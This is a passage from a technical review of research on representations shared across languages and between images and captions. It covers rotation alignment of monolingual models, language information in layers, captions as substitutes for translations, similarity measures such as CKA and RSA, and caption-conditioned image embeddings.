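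A high score means that several languages activate a feature, but they might do so for different reasons. So the researchers also traced which features contributed to particular predictions, such as the word that completes "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four". They again found groups of multilingual features in the middle layers. Translations could still have contributed to these features, because some of the training text came from FineWeb2, one of the collections in which Shao and colleagues found bilingual pages.

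A stricter test is to compare models that have each learned a single language. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared small models of the same design in English and eight other languages. Each model had its own parameters, vocabulary and text, and English made up at most 0.1% of the text for the other eight languages.

The coordinates of two such models have nothing to do with each other, so an English vector cannot be compared directly with a German one. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for a rotation that lines the two spaces up. If the rows of $X$ are the English model's vectors for a set of sentences and the rows of $Y$ are the German model's vectors for their translations, the best rotation is

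$$W^\star = \underset{W^\top W = I}{\arg\min}\;\lVert XW - Y\rVert_F^2.$$

The condition $W^\top W = I$ allows only rotations and reflections, which keep every length and angle, so they can turn one arrangement of sentences towards another but cannot reshape it. The researchers fitted each rotation on about 4,000 translation pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others. Averaged over all 36 language pairs, the nearest vector belonged to the right translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. A map that could also stretch the space did worse, at 81.4%.

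The rotated vectors also carried information that the German model could use. Zhou and colleagues gave the German model a sentence about the capital of one country and replaced the model's vectors for that country's name with rotated vectors for another country from the English model. This made the other country's capital more probable in 85% of cases. Replacement vectors from the German model itself did so in 98% of cases, and random vectors in about half. Across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the rotated vectors succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases.

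Zhou and colleagues needed translations to find the rotation, but the models had already learned similar arrangements without them. As in the experiment without bilingual pages, the match was closer for sentences than for words. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, sentence vectors from different models averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 for mismatched sentences, and word vectors averaged 0.38, compared with 0.03 for mismatched words. Differences in word order may explain some of the gap between sentences and words, because these models represent each word using the words before it.

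Zhou and colleagues compared separate models, which cannot strictly share a feature because they have no common space. But their results suggest how a shared feature could form within one model. If English and German text lead to nearly the same arrangement of concepts, a single model with limited capacity can store that arrangement once. The results also suggest that this should work best with more training text and with languages that have similar grammar, because the separate models matched more closely under those conditions. Sentence similarity was 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

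### Language information in every layer

Middle layers that share features across languages can still encode which language a sentence is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, studied the 16-layer model Llama 3.2 1B. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament's records in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and calculated the average vector for each language. In the layers they report in detail, at least 98% of sentences were closest to the average of their own language, although the content was the same in all three. A classifier trained to tell 200 languages apart scored 0.91 out of 1 in the first layer and at least 0.88 in every later layer.

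The information goes beyond spelling. "Este documento será publicado esta semana" is correct in both Portuguese and Spanish. Its vector lay between the two languages, but moved when a sentence clearly in one of them came before it.

Martins and Dunn argue against dividing the layers into those that contain information about language and those that do not. They do not rule out shared concepts in the same layers, and a short calculation shows why their tests could not. Suppose the vector of every sentence is

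$$h = c + o_L,$$

where the content $c$ is identical in all languages and $o_L$ is a constant offset for language $L$. In a parallel corpus the average content $m$ is the same for every language, so the average vector for language $L$ is $m + o_L$. If the offsets are at right angles to the content, the squared distance from a sentence to the average of its own language is $\lVert c-m\rVert^2$. To the average of another language $M$ it is

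$$\lVert c-m\rVert^2 + \lVert o_L-o_M\rVert^2,$$

which is always larger, however small the offsets are. Every sentence would then be closest to its own language's average, and a classifier could identify the language every time, although the languages shared every content feature. A constant offset between images and captions has the same effect in CLIP.

Both lines of evidence concern Llama 3.2 1B, where the transcoder study also found that multilingual features peak in the middle layers. Information about which language to use is useful in a model that writes in many languages. The study found that a small set of features in the last layers determines the output language, based on information from the early layers. Suppressing one language's features and activating another's could change the language of the output.

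### What images have in common with text

These experiments separate three possible sources of shared features. First, two languages have similar statistics because their speakers write about similar things in similar combinations. Second, a multilingual model processes both languages with common parameters and a partly common vocabulary, which includes names, numerals and related words. Third, some of its training text consists of explicit translation pairs. Zhou and colleagues' models had only the similar statistics, and this was enough to produce similar arrangements of concepts. Translation pairs mainly improved translation and the match between words.

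| Support | Two languages in one language model | Images and text in CLIP | Images and text in a multimodal language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar statistics | Strong, especially for related languages | Partial | Partial |
| Common parameters | Nearly all | None | Those of the language model |
| Common vocabulary | Names, numerals, related words | Only writing that appears in pictures | Only writing that appears in pictures |
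| Explicit pairs | A fraction of a percent of web text | All training data | Most of the training data that links the two |

Photographs and texts record the same world, and in both, cars appear with streets and boats with water. But writers leave out what readers take for granted, in German much as in English. Photographs still show these things, which is why sky appears in many more photographs than captions. Images also have no grammar, and similarity of grammar was the best predictor of how well two languages matched. The statistics of images and text should therefore be less alike than those of two languages. They are still related, since Shen and colleagues could use a rotation to carry some content from an image encoder into a language model.

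CLIP's image and text encoders share no parameters, so only the caption pairs connect them. A multilingual language model, by contrast, could still match most sentences across languages if it were trained without any translations. This is an inference from how the models work. If it is right, evidence that languages need few pairs doesn't show that images do. If anything, the quality of the pairs should matter more for images.

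### Images as a substitute for translations

Captions in two languages can also connect the languages to each other, with photographs in the place of translations. This makes it possible to measure what passes through an image. Suppose an English captioner and a German captioner independently describe an image $X$ and write the captions $E$ and $G$. Whatever the captions reveal about each other has to come from the image, so

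$$I(E;G) \le \min\{I(E;X),\, I(G;X)\}.$$

In the scene with ten attributes, each caption carries 3 bits about the scene but only 0.9 bits about the other caption, whereas a translation carries 9.9 bits about its original. Training can partly make up for the small overlap between captions by averaging over many photographs. For example, the English and German words for "zebra" both occur with pictures of zebras, even if one captioner sometimes leaves the zebra out. Averaging cannot help with content that photographs don't show, or with things that speakers of the two languages regularly describe differently.

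#### Early experiments with both kinds of pair

Kádár, Elliott and colleagues (2018) compared translated captions with independently written ones in *Lessons learned in multilingual grounded language learning*. They trained a small network to match photographs with captions, using the 29,000 training photographs of Multi30K, which has German captions of both kinds. They then measured how often the network's ten highest-ranked captions for a photograph included a correct one. When ranking German captions, the network achieved 39.5% after training on German captions alone. Adding English captions to the training raised this to 58.3% when the German captions were translations of them and to 62.0% when the German captions were written independently. When the network ranked English captions, using translated or independent German captions in training made almost no difference (67.4% and 67.9%).

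Translations therefore had no advantage for this task, because two independent captions of the ten-attribute scene cover 5.1 attributes on average, while a caption and its translation cover the same three. But the test captions were also independent, which favours a network trained on independent captions, and the results were about equal in a version with four languages. The task was to match captions with photographs, and Kádár and colleagues did not test whether the network matched German sentences with their English translations.

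The captions in the two languages did not need to describe the same photographs. English captions for half of the photographs and German captions for the other half worked about as well as captions in both languages for one half. However, in this comparison, adding the second language helped German only slightly and did not help English.

*MURAL*, by Jain, Guo and colleagues (2021), combined the two kinds of pair on a much larger scale. The model learned from 1.8 billion web images with alt-text in 110 languages and 6 billion translation pairs in 109. One text encoder served both tasks, and training minimised a weighted sum of two contrastive losses:

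$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{image}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image–text}} + w_{\text{text}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text–text}}.$$

A model trained on translation pairs as well as images and alt-text did better at retrieval on Wikipedia images than a similar model trained without the translations. The gain was 8.1 points for eight languages with little data and 1.7 points for nine with plenty. For Tajik, the score rose from 21.2 to 35.3. More than half of the alt-text was in English, so many languages had few captions of their own, and translations let them benefit from the English ones. On Multi30K, Czech gained nearly 17 points and English lost about one.

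Jain and colleagues gave the text encoder a separate final layer for each task. Such layers often improve contrastive learning, but they also suit these two tasks in particular. A text vector should play down what photographs don't show when it has to match a photograph, but keep that information when it has to match a translation.

#### Images as the only link

In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment Through Contrastive Image-Caption Tuning*, Krasner, Lanuzo and Anastasopoulos (2025) trained an encoder on captioned photographs without any translation pairs. They machine-translated the English captions of 118,000 MSCOCO photographs into Spanish, Japanese and Hindi, but gave each photograph a caption in only one of the four languages. For comparison, they trained another encoder to match the English captions directly with their translations.

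To test the encoders, they took a sentence in each of 203 other languages and searched for its translation among 1,012 English sentences. They also trained a small classifier on English examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it in several languages. Random guessing on this second test would be right a third of the time.

| Further training of the encoder | Correct translation found | Inference in English | Inference in 14 other languages |
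|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 50% | 43% |
| Images with English captions | 18.3% | 53% | 48% |
| Images with captions in four languages | 55.7% | 55% | 51% |
| English captions with their translations | 62.2% | 67% | 61% |

Images worked nearly as well as translations for finding matching sentences, but much worse for inference. The gap was already present in English, where the classifier does not have to transfer between languages. Moving from English to the other languages lowered scores by about four points with images and about six with translations. Images therefore linked the languages well, but the resulting vectors held less of the information that inference needs. Whether one sentence follows from another often depends on a negation, a tense or a reason, which photographs rarely show. Haley and colleagues' finding that images help predict nouns more than verbs is consistent with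 this.

The encoder, XLM-R, had already been trained on text in many languages, including 92 of the 203. Training it on images with English captions alone raised its score from 0.5% to 18.3%, so some of the correspondence between languages already existed and the images only made it easier to find. It is hard to know how much images could contribute without the earlier training on text.

Quechua is a better test because XLM-R was not trained on it. When Krasner and colleagues added Quechua captions, the share of Quechua sentences matched correctly rose from 18.0% to 29.2%. The encoder trained on translations, which included no Quechua, matched 13.1% correctly.

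Machine translation might have made the task too easy, since every caption reflected an English speaker's choice of what to mention. Krasner and colleagues tested this with Multi30K. Training on independent English and German captions gave 40.4% across all languages, and replacing the German captions with translations gave 38.7%, so using independent captions did no harm. But XLM-R was already strong in both English and German, and the people who wrote the captions probably had similar ideas about what to mention.

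#### English words and Hindi speech

Differences between annotators do far more harm when the model starts with no connection between the languages. Pirlogeanu, Oneata and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language*, tried to find the Hindi equivalents of 100 written English words in recordings of people describing photographs. They had no transcripts to learn from, so they used English descriptions of the photographs written by three captioning programs.

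To find the Hindi for "car", the method collects the recordings $P$ whose photographs have "car" in their English description, and a sample $N$ of recordings whose photographs do not. It then looks for a stretch of sound that recurs in $P$ and is rare in $N$. The score at time $t$ in a recording $a$ is

$$s(a,t) = \sum_{a'\in P,\;a'\neq a} s(a,a',t) \;-\; \sum_{\bar a\in N} s(a,\bar a,t),$$

where $s(a,a',t)$ measures how well the sound at that moment matches anything in the other recording. Pirlogeanu and colleagues counted one of the ten best stretches for a word as correct if it sufficiently overlapped a Hindi translation of the word. They repeated the test with English recordings of the same photographs, and with transcripts instead of image descriptions to select the recordings.

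| Speech | Text used to select recordings | Correct stretches |
|---|---|---|
| English | English transcripts | 94.3% |
| English | Descriptions of the images | 75.4% |
| Hindi | Hindi transcripts | 89.8% |
| Hindi | Descriptions of the images | 49.9% |

With transcripts, the method worked almost as well for Hindi speech as for English. Using the image instead lowered performance by 19 points in English, because a speaker may not mention the same things as a captioning program, and by 40 points in Hindi. The extra 21 points are a rough estimate of the added effect of differences in language and culture between the speakers and the source of the descriptions.

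The captioning programs did not cause most of this mismatch. When English-speaking annotators used one of the 100 words for a photograph, Hindi speakers used a translation of it only 22% of the time, and in the other direction the figure was 37%. The programs' descriptions matched the Hindi speakers' descriptions slightly better than the English speakers' did. Errors in the automatic Hindi transcripts and gaps in the dictionary must account for some of the mismatches, but many are systematic. Where English speakers named baseball, golf or bowling, Hindi speakers often just said *khel* ("game") or mentioned the field or the players. They also described a castle as an old building, and mentioned the tables and chairs in a restaurant instead of the restaurant itself.

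Omissions that vary from speaker to speaker weaken the evidence, but more recordings can compensate for them. A consistent difference between languages is harder to overcome. If Hindi speakers nearly always call golf a game (*khel*), more photographs of golf will strengthen the link between "golf" and *khel*. A translator working from an English sentence that mentions golf would have to find a Hindi word for it.

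Images also fail to separate things that usually appear together. Without the subtraction of $N$, only 23.6% of the Hindi stretches were correct, because the method often picked common grammatical words or the names of neighbouring objects. Subtraction did not fix every error. Most photographs tagged "fire" showed fire engines or fire stations, and for one of them the method returned the Hindi for "car" without the subtraction and "extinguish" with it. The captioning programs often used the phrase "body of water", so "body" was linked to the Hindi words for water and river.

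## Whether fuller captions make image–text pairs behave like translations

If lost information is all that separates caption pairs from translation pairs, fuller captions should remove the difference. In the scene with ten yes-or-no attributes, images and captions use the same direction for every attribute, and each caption reports $m$ attributes chosen at random. Over many such pairs, the similarity between two images and the similarity between their captions have a correlation of exactly $m/10$, which rises from 0.3 with three attributes to 1 with all ten. The correlation also depends on which attributes the captions report. If every caption reports the same three, it is $\sqrt{3/10}$, or about 0.55, compared with 0.3 when the three are chosen at random.

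Some researchers test the prediction by changing the captions given to trained models, which affects only the measurement. Others change the captions used in training, which can change the models' features. In the first kind of test, a longer caption may therefore raise the score without any change to the image encoder.

### Comparing separately trained models

Most of the measurements compare a vision model trained only on images, such as DINOv2, with a language model trained only on text. The two models' coordinates are unrelated, like those of Zhou and colleagues' separate language models, but one can still compare how the models arrange the same $n$ items.

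One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, takes the $k$ images closest to image $i$, written $N_k^X(i)$, and the $k$ captions closest to its caption, $N_k^Y(i)$, and counts the overlap:

$$s = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares complete tables of similarities. If $K_X$ holds the products of all image vectors with one another and $K_Y$ those of all caption vectors, after subtracting each model's average vector, then

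$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\lVert K_X\rVert_F\,\lVert K_Y\rVert_F}.$$

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks all pairs of images by distance, ranks the pairs of captions in the same way, and correlates the two rankings. All three measures equal 1 when the arrangements are identical.

CKA, RSA and mutual nearest neighbours measure different aspects of similarity. CKA mostly reflects the broadest contrasts, such as animals against buildings, because large similarities contribute most to the score. RSA weights every comparison of two distances equally, including many near-ties. Mutual nearest neighbours depends on how crowded the collection is. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLlama on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia and found that the two models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest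 neighbours. When the search covered 15 million items, they shared 0.8%. In a crowded collection, the photograph nearest to one of a car may show another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption describes the same model of car.

As the collection grew, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement than image–caption pairs did. Agreement between images and captions was also stable when $k$, the number of neighbours, was kept at 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items is about 1%, so at this size the measure mainly tests agreement on broad categories.

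### Captions from one sentence to a thousand words

Koepke and colleagues had Gemini describe the photographs in ImageNet's validation set at seven lengths, from one sentence of under 15 words to more than 1,000 words. They compared DINOv2's vectors for the photographs with 12 language models' vectors for the descriptions. The agreement between two vision models that processed the same photographs served as a ceiling. Agreement between images and captions rose with length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the ceiling.

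| Measure | Image–caption agreement as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA, within each ImageNet class | 77–85% |
| RSA, averages of the classes | about 84% |

The same pattern appeared on the 1,024 Wikipedia images. With longer descriptions, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, and both levelled off at about 250 words. Two language models given the same descriptions had an RSA of 0.92 to 0.99. The original Wikipedia captions did worse than even Gemini's shortest descriptions. They also lowered the agreement between language models, so they are probably noisy as well as short.

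To see why CKA and RSA differ so much, the researchers kept only the few directions in which each set of ImageNet vectors varies most. RSA was 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. CKA hardly changed, because those three directions carry 80% of its weight. Adding the remaining directions lowered the agreement between two vision models by only 0.02 and between two language models by 0.003. The remaining directions therefore contain finer structure rather than noise, and this structure is consistent within each modality but does not match between them.

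Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share categories but organise the detail within them differently. The results in the table complicate this a little, because the order within classes comes closer to its ceiling than the order across all photographs. This is probably because nearly all pairs of photographs come from different classes and are often about equally far apart, so small disagreements can greatly change the overall ranking.

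### Shortening captions while keeping the images

DOCCI is a collection of photographs with long descriptions written by people. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) used a language model to shorten these descriptions to about 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of their length. The photographs stayed the same, so only the text could change the results. The researchers measured the overlap of ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items.

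Agreement fell as the captions became shorter, which confirms that lost detail matters. Even with the full human-written captions, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored just above 0.3, well below the score of about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. CLIP's two encoders scored only 0.29, although they had trained on image–caption pairs. CLIP's loss rewards placing a photograph near its own caption, which this measure does not test.

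The captions were shortened less than the percentages suggest. In a published example, the "10%" version of a 177-word description of a teddy bear has 35 words, about three times the length of an ordinary MSCOCO caption. It still mentions the hat, the bow and the dresser, but it drops the colour of the paws and the wall behind the dresser. The instructions were always to keep the most important content, so the omissions were probably more predictable than those of separate captioners. According to the calculation with ten attributes, predictable omissions should lower agreement less than unpredictable ones.

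How informative a caption is also depends on more than its length. Koepke and colleagues had found that, among recent language models, those with better reasoning and general knowledge no longer agree more with vision models. Herbst and colleagues found that they still do on DOCCI. The correlation between a language model's general knowledge score and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66 with full DOCCI captions and 0.59 with the shortest ones. It was 0.46 on Wikipedia captions and 0.26 on another collection with short captions. Clean captions that describe what is visible seem to matter more for this trend than long ones.

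### Several captions for one image

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, measured agreement by how well a linear map could predict one model's vectors from the other's. They fitted the map on some of 1,000 MSCOCO pairs and tested it on the rest. Unlike the measures above, this one can differ by direction, so caption vectors might predict image vectors better than the reverse.

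Agreement between images and captions depended on their content. Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees had little effect, though removing colour slightly lowered the scores of three further families of language models. Showing only the foreground objects lowered agreement, and showing only the background lowered it more. Keeping only the nouns in captions made caption vectors harder to predict from images, and scrambling the word order made them hardest to predict. In the main set of models, neither change significantly worsened predictions of image vectors from captions. The information captions provide about image vectors seems to come largely from individual words.

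The researchers then averaged the vectors of several captions of the same photograph. Agreement rose with each of the five human captions. It kept rising as they added paraphrases by Gemini, until it levelled off at about ten captions. When they shuffled the captions among the photographs, averaging had no effect. The calculation with ten attributes predicts a similar curve. If each caption reports three attributes at random, averaging $K$ captions raises the correlation between image and caption similarities to

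$$\frac{3K}{7+3K},$$

which is 0.3 for one caption, 0.68 for five and 0.81 for ten.

However, the gain beyond five captions must have another source, because Gemini worked from the existing captions and could combine their content but not add new observations. Part of the benefit probably comes from averaging out incidental differences in wording, which also distinguish one good translation from another. Averaging helped even when the captions were scrambled or reduced to nouns.

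Adding captions can lower the nearest-neighbour score without making the arrangements of images and captions any less alike. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of captions per image from one to 11, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in each arrangement fell from 0.110 to 0.008. But they entered the captions as separate items instead of averaging them, so a caption's nearest neighbours were mostly other captions of the same image, which have no counterparts among the images. Two other similarity measures, CKA and RSA, stayed almost constant on the same data.

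### Matching images and text without any pairs

If image and caption vectors are arranged similarly, it may be possible to match them without knowing which caption belongs to which image. Researchers first did this for word vectors in different languages. *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) extends it to images and text. Its method, GeoWarP, sorts the image vectors into 30 clusters and the caption vectors into another 30, then searches for the pairing of clusters that gives the highest CKA, so that clusters with similar relations to the others are paired. After repeating this on 30 random samples, it matches individual items and computes the rotation that best fits the matches. It then alternates between improving the matches and improving the rotation.

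The researchers fitted each rotation to images and captions from different photographs, so the data contained no hidden pairs. They then tested it on 40,504 other MSCOCO photographs by measuring the share of captions that lay closer to a photograph than its own caption did. A random rotation would score 0.5 and a perfect one 0. The average over 21 combinations of models was 0.154, which means about 6,200 captions lay closer to the photograph than the right one. CLIP scored 0.0006, or about 24 captions. For two language models that had embedded the same English passages, GeoWarP scored 0.0000 to four decimal places. With images and captions, it therefore recovers broad image categories but very few exact matches.

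For most combinations of models, the method also worked on three datasets with long captions, but longer captions brought no clear improvement. The rotations from two of these datasets, DOCCI and DCI, were worse at classifying photographs than those from MSCOCO. This is a poor test of caption length alone, because the long-caption datasets are much smaller, with 7,805 to 19,561 images compared with 82,783 in MSCOCO's training set. Another limitation is that the matching tests all used MSCOCO's short captions.

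In a further experiment, Schnaus and colleagues asked a language model to imagine the scene a caption describes, then averaged its vectors for the description it wrote instead of its vectors for the caption's words. This raised CKA with the images by 0.099 on MSCOCO but lowered it by 0.144 on DOCCI, which has long captions. With a smaller language model, the effect on DOCCI was −0.108 for the full caption, −0.057 for half of it, and +0.087 for the first sentence alone.

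The language model never saw the photographs. If $X$ is the image, $Y$ the caption and $G$ the imagined description, then

$$I(X;G) \le I(X;Y),$$

because $G$ depends on the image only through the caption. The imagined details may be typical of such scenes, but they cannot add information about this one. Longer text can therefore bring a caption's vector closer to the arrangement of the images without restoring anything that the captioner left out.

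### Content that words leave out and content arranged differently

Captions of several hundred words still leave a difference between images and text. One explanation is that some visual content is hard to describe concisely. A caption can easily say that a tree has yellow leaves, but describing the outline and position of each leaf would take an enormous number of words. The other explanation is that both models represent the same content but weight it differently.

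Suppose that every caption states a car's model and its pose, and that both AI models represent both facts. Let the squared distance between two cars be

$$w_{\text{model}}\,[\text{models differ}] + w_{\text{pose}}\,[\text{poses differ}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If pose has more weight in the vision model and car model has more weight in the language model, the nearest neighbours can differ for every car. The neighbour score would then be zero although no information was missing. Stretching the directions for pose and car model would make the two arrangements identical.

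Koepke and colleagues favour this second explanation. They argue that longer captions would have closed the gap if missing descriptions were the cause. But the levelling-off also fits the first explanation, because Gemini's later paragraphs may add detail about what is easy to describe and still omit the outlines of the leaves. This omitted content could be the structure that vision models share with each other but not with language models. The high agreement between language models does not rule this out, since they all receive the same text. Averaging the vectors of hundreds of words may also obscure details in the same way in every language model.

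The imagined descriptions are stronger evidence that organisation matters, because they improved agreement without adding information. Information and organisation probably both contribute to the remaining difference, but none of these experiments measures how much each contributes.

A more direct test would use captions that state a property such as pose, and check whether a simple classifier can recover that property from the caption vectors. If it can, but nearest neighbours still don't match in pose, the difference lies in how the vectors are organised. If it can't, the language model's vectors have lost the property.

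The comparison with translation also needs a different control, because the two language models used to set the text ceiling in these studies read the same text, which is an easier case than a translation. One could instead give one model an English description and the other its German translation, then repeat the test with two long descriptions of the same photograph written by different people. If the independent descriptions agreed no better than an image and its caption do, the captioner's choices could explain the difference without modality playing a part.

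### Training on longer captions

These measurements don't show what a model would learn from fuller captions. Schrodi and colleagues' experiments address this directly, and CLIP models trained on fuller captions had a smaller modality gap. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions*, Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues (2026) separate the text encoder's contribution to such gains from the image encoder's. They froze the image encoder of BLIP, another contrastively trained model, and trained only its text encoder on 500,000 images with captions and paragraphs written by an AI model. The table shows how often a correct text ranked first for an image. For comparison, it includes Long-CLIP, which other researchers had trained on a million long captions.

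| Text used for further training | Flickr30k (short captions) | MSCOCO (short captions) | DOCCI (long captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 41.0% | 49.5% |
| One AI-written caption | 53.0% | 37.5% | 18.6% |
| Original caption and a paragraph | 56.6% | 38.4% | 66.1% |
| Long-CLIP, larger version | 54.2% | 28.3% | 51.6% |

Training on short captions badly damaged retrieval with long descriptions, and adding a paragraph improved it by almost 17 points over the original model. The image vectors were the same in every BLIP run, so they must already have contained details that BLIP's text encoder could not use. The gain is good evidence that text encoders need training on long text, but it does not show that fuller captions make an image encoder represent more.

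Training on more short captions did not work as well as training on a paragraph. For finding the caption that matches an image on Flickr30k, training on the original caption and five AI-written ones gave 53.7%, compared with 54.0% for the original alone. For finding the image that matches a caption, the extra captions raised the score from 34.8% to 36.7%, still below the 43.3% of the model without further training.

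AI-written text also introduces errors. Ghazanfari and colleagues had a second AI model rate each paragraph's accuracy from 0 to 10, and had paragraphs that scored below 5 rewritten up to three times. This removes the worst cases, but a mediocre paragraph can still pass, and the second model may miss the first one's mistakes. In the teddy bear example, the original caption says only that the bear's paws are tan, but the half-length version adds that they are resting on the floor, although the instructions forbade additions.

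A single captioning model may also leave out the same things every time, such as shadows, whereas human captioners vary in what they omit. The theory of omitted properties therefore implies that longer but uniform captions could be worse for some properties than shorter, more varied ones. This is an inference that the retrieval scores above cannot test.

### Image vectors that depend on the caption

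Another remedy accepts that captions are selective and lets the image vector change to suit each one. Lavoie, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Caption Diversity in Contrastive Vision-Language Pretraining*, do this in a model called Llip. Its image encoder produces several vectors for each image, and the caption determines how to mix them. In a simplified form, the vector of image $i$ for caption $j$ is

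$$z_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_{ijk}\,v_{ik}, \qquad \phi_{ijk} = \frac{e^{q_j\cdot r_{ik}/\tau}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{q_j\cdot r_{il}/\tau}}.$$

Here $v_{ik}$ is the $k$th vector of the image, $r_{ik}$ is a label the model computes for that vector, and $q_j$ is a query computed from the caption. The better a label fits the query, the more weight its vector gets.

Suppose the image encoder keeps a separate vector for each of the scene's ten attributes. A caption that reports three of them can then be compared with only the three matching vectors, which raises the cosine between image and caption from 0.55 to 1. If one of the three statements is false, the cosine is 0.33. The margin between the true and the false caption grows from 0.37 to 0.67, and the image encoder does not have to discard the other seven attributes.

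With this mixing, a model could in principle build $z_{ij}$ from the caption alone and ignore the image. The contrastive loss prevents this because the same caption is also paired with wrong images in the batch, and the similarity for those pairs has to be low.

Lavoie and colleagues trained Llip and CLIP on the same 2.5 billion pairs. With the largest encoder, Llip classified 83.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, 1.4 points more than CLIP, and retrieval on MSCOCO improved by 6.0%. Part of the improvement over a standard contrastive model did not come from the captions. When the researchers built Llip up step by step from SigLIP, averaging 64 image vectors helped, and using the caption to set the weights brought a further clear gain.

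Later methods make the selection finer or require no training. *β-CLIP* (2025) divides a caption into sentences and phrases and uses each to gather matching image features. In *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models* (2025), Kawarada, Yamada and colleagues prompt an existing multimodal model to describe an image in one word with respect to a condition, such as colour, and use the model's internal vector as the embedding. This method did better than CLIP on tests of similarity under such conditions.

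These methods match an image to a partial description by leaving the rest of the image out of the comparison. A faithful translation needs no such selection, because the whole source sentence is relevant to it. The selection also makes shared features harder to study. A mixed vector may resemble the caption partly because the caption determined the mixture, so a researcher who wants to know what the image encoder represents would have to examine the separate image vectors before any caption is used to select among them.
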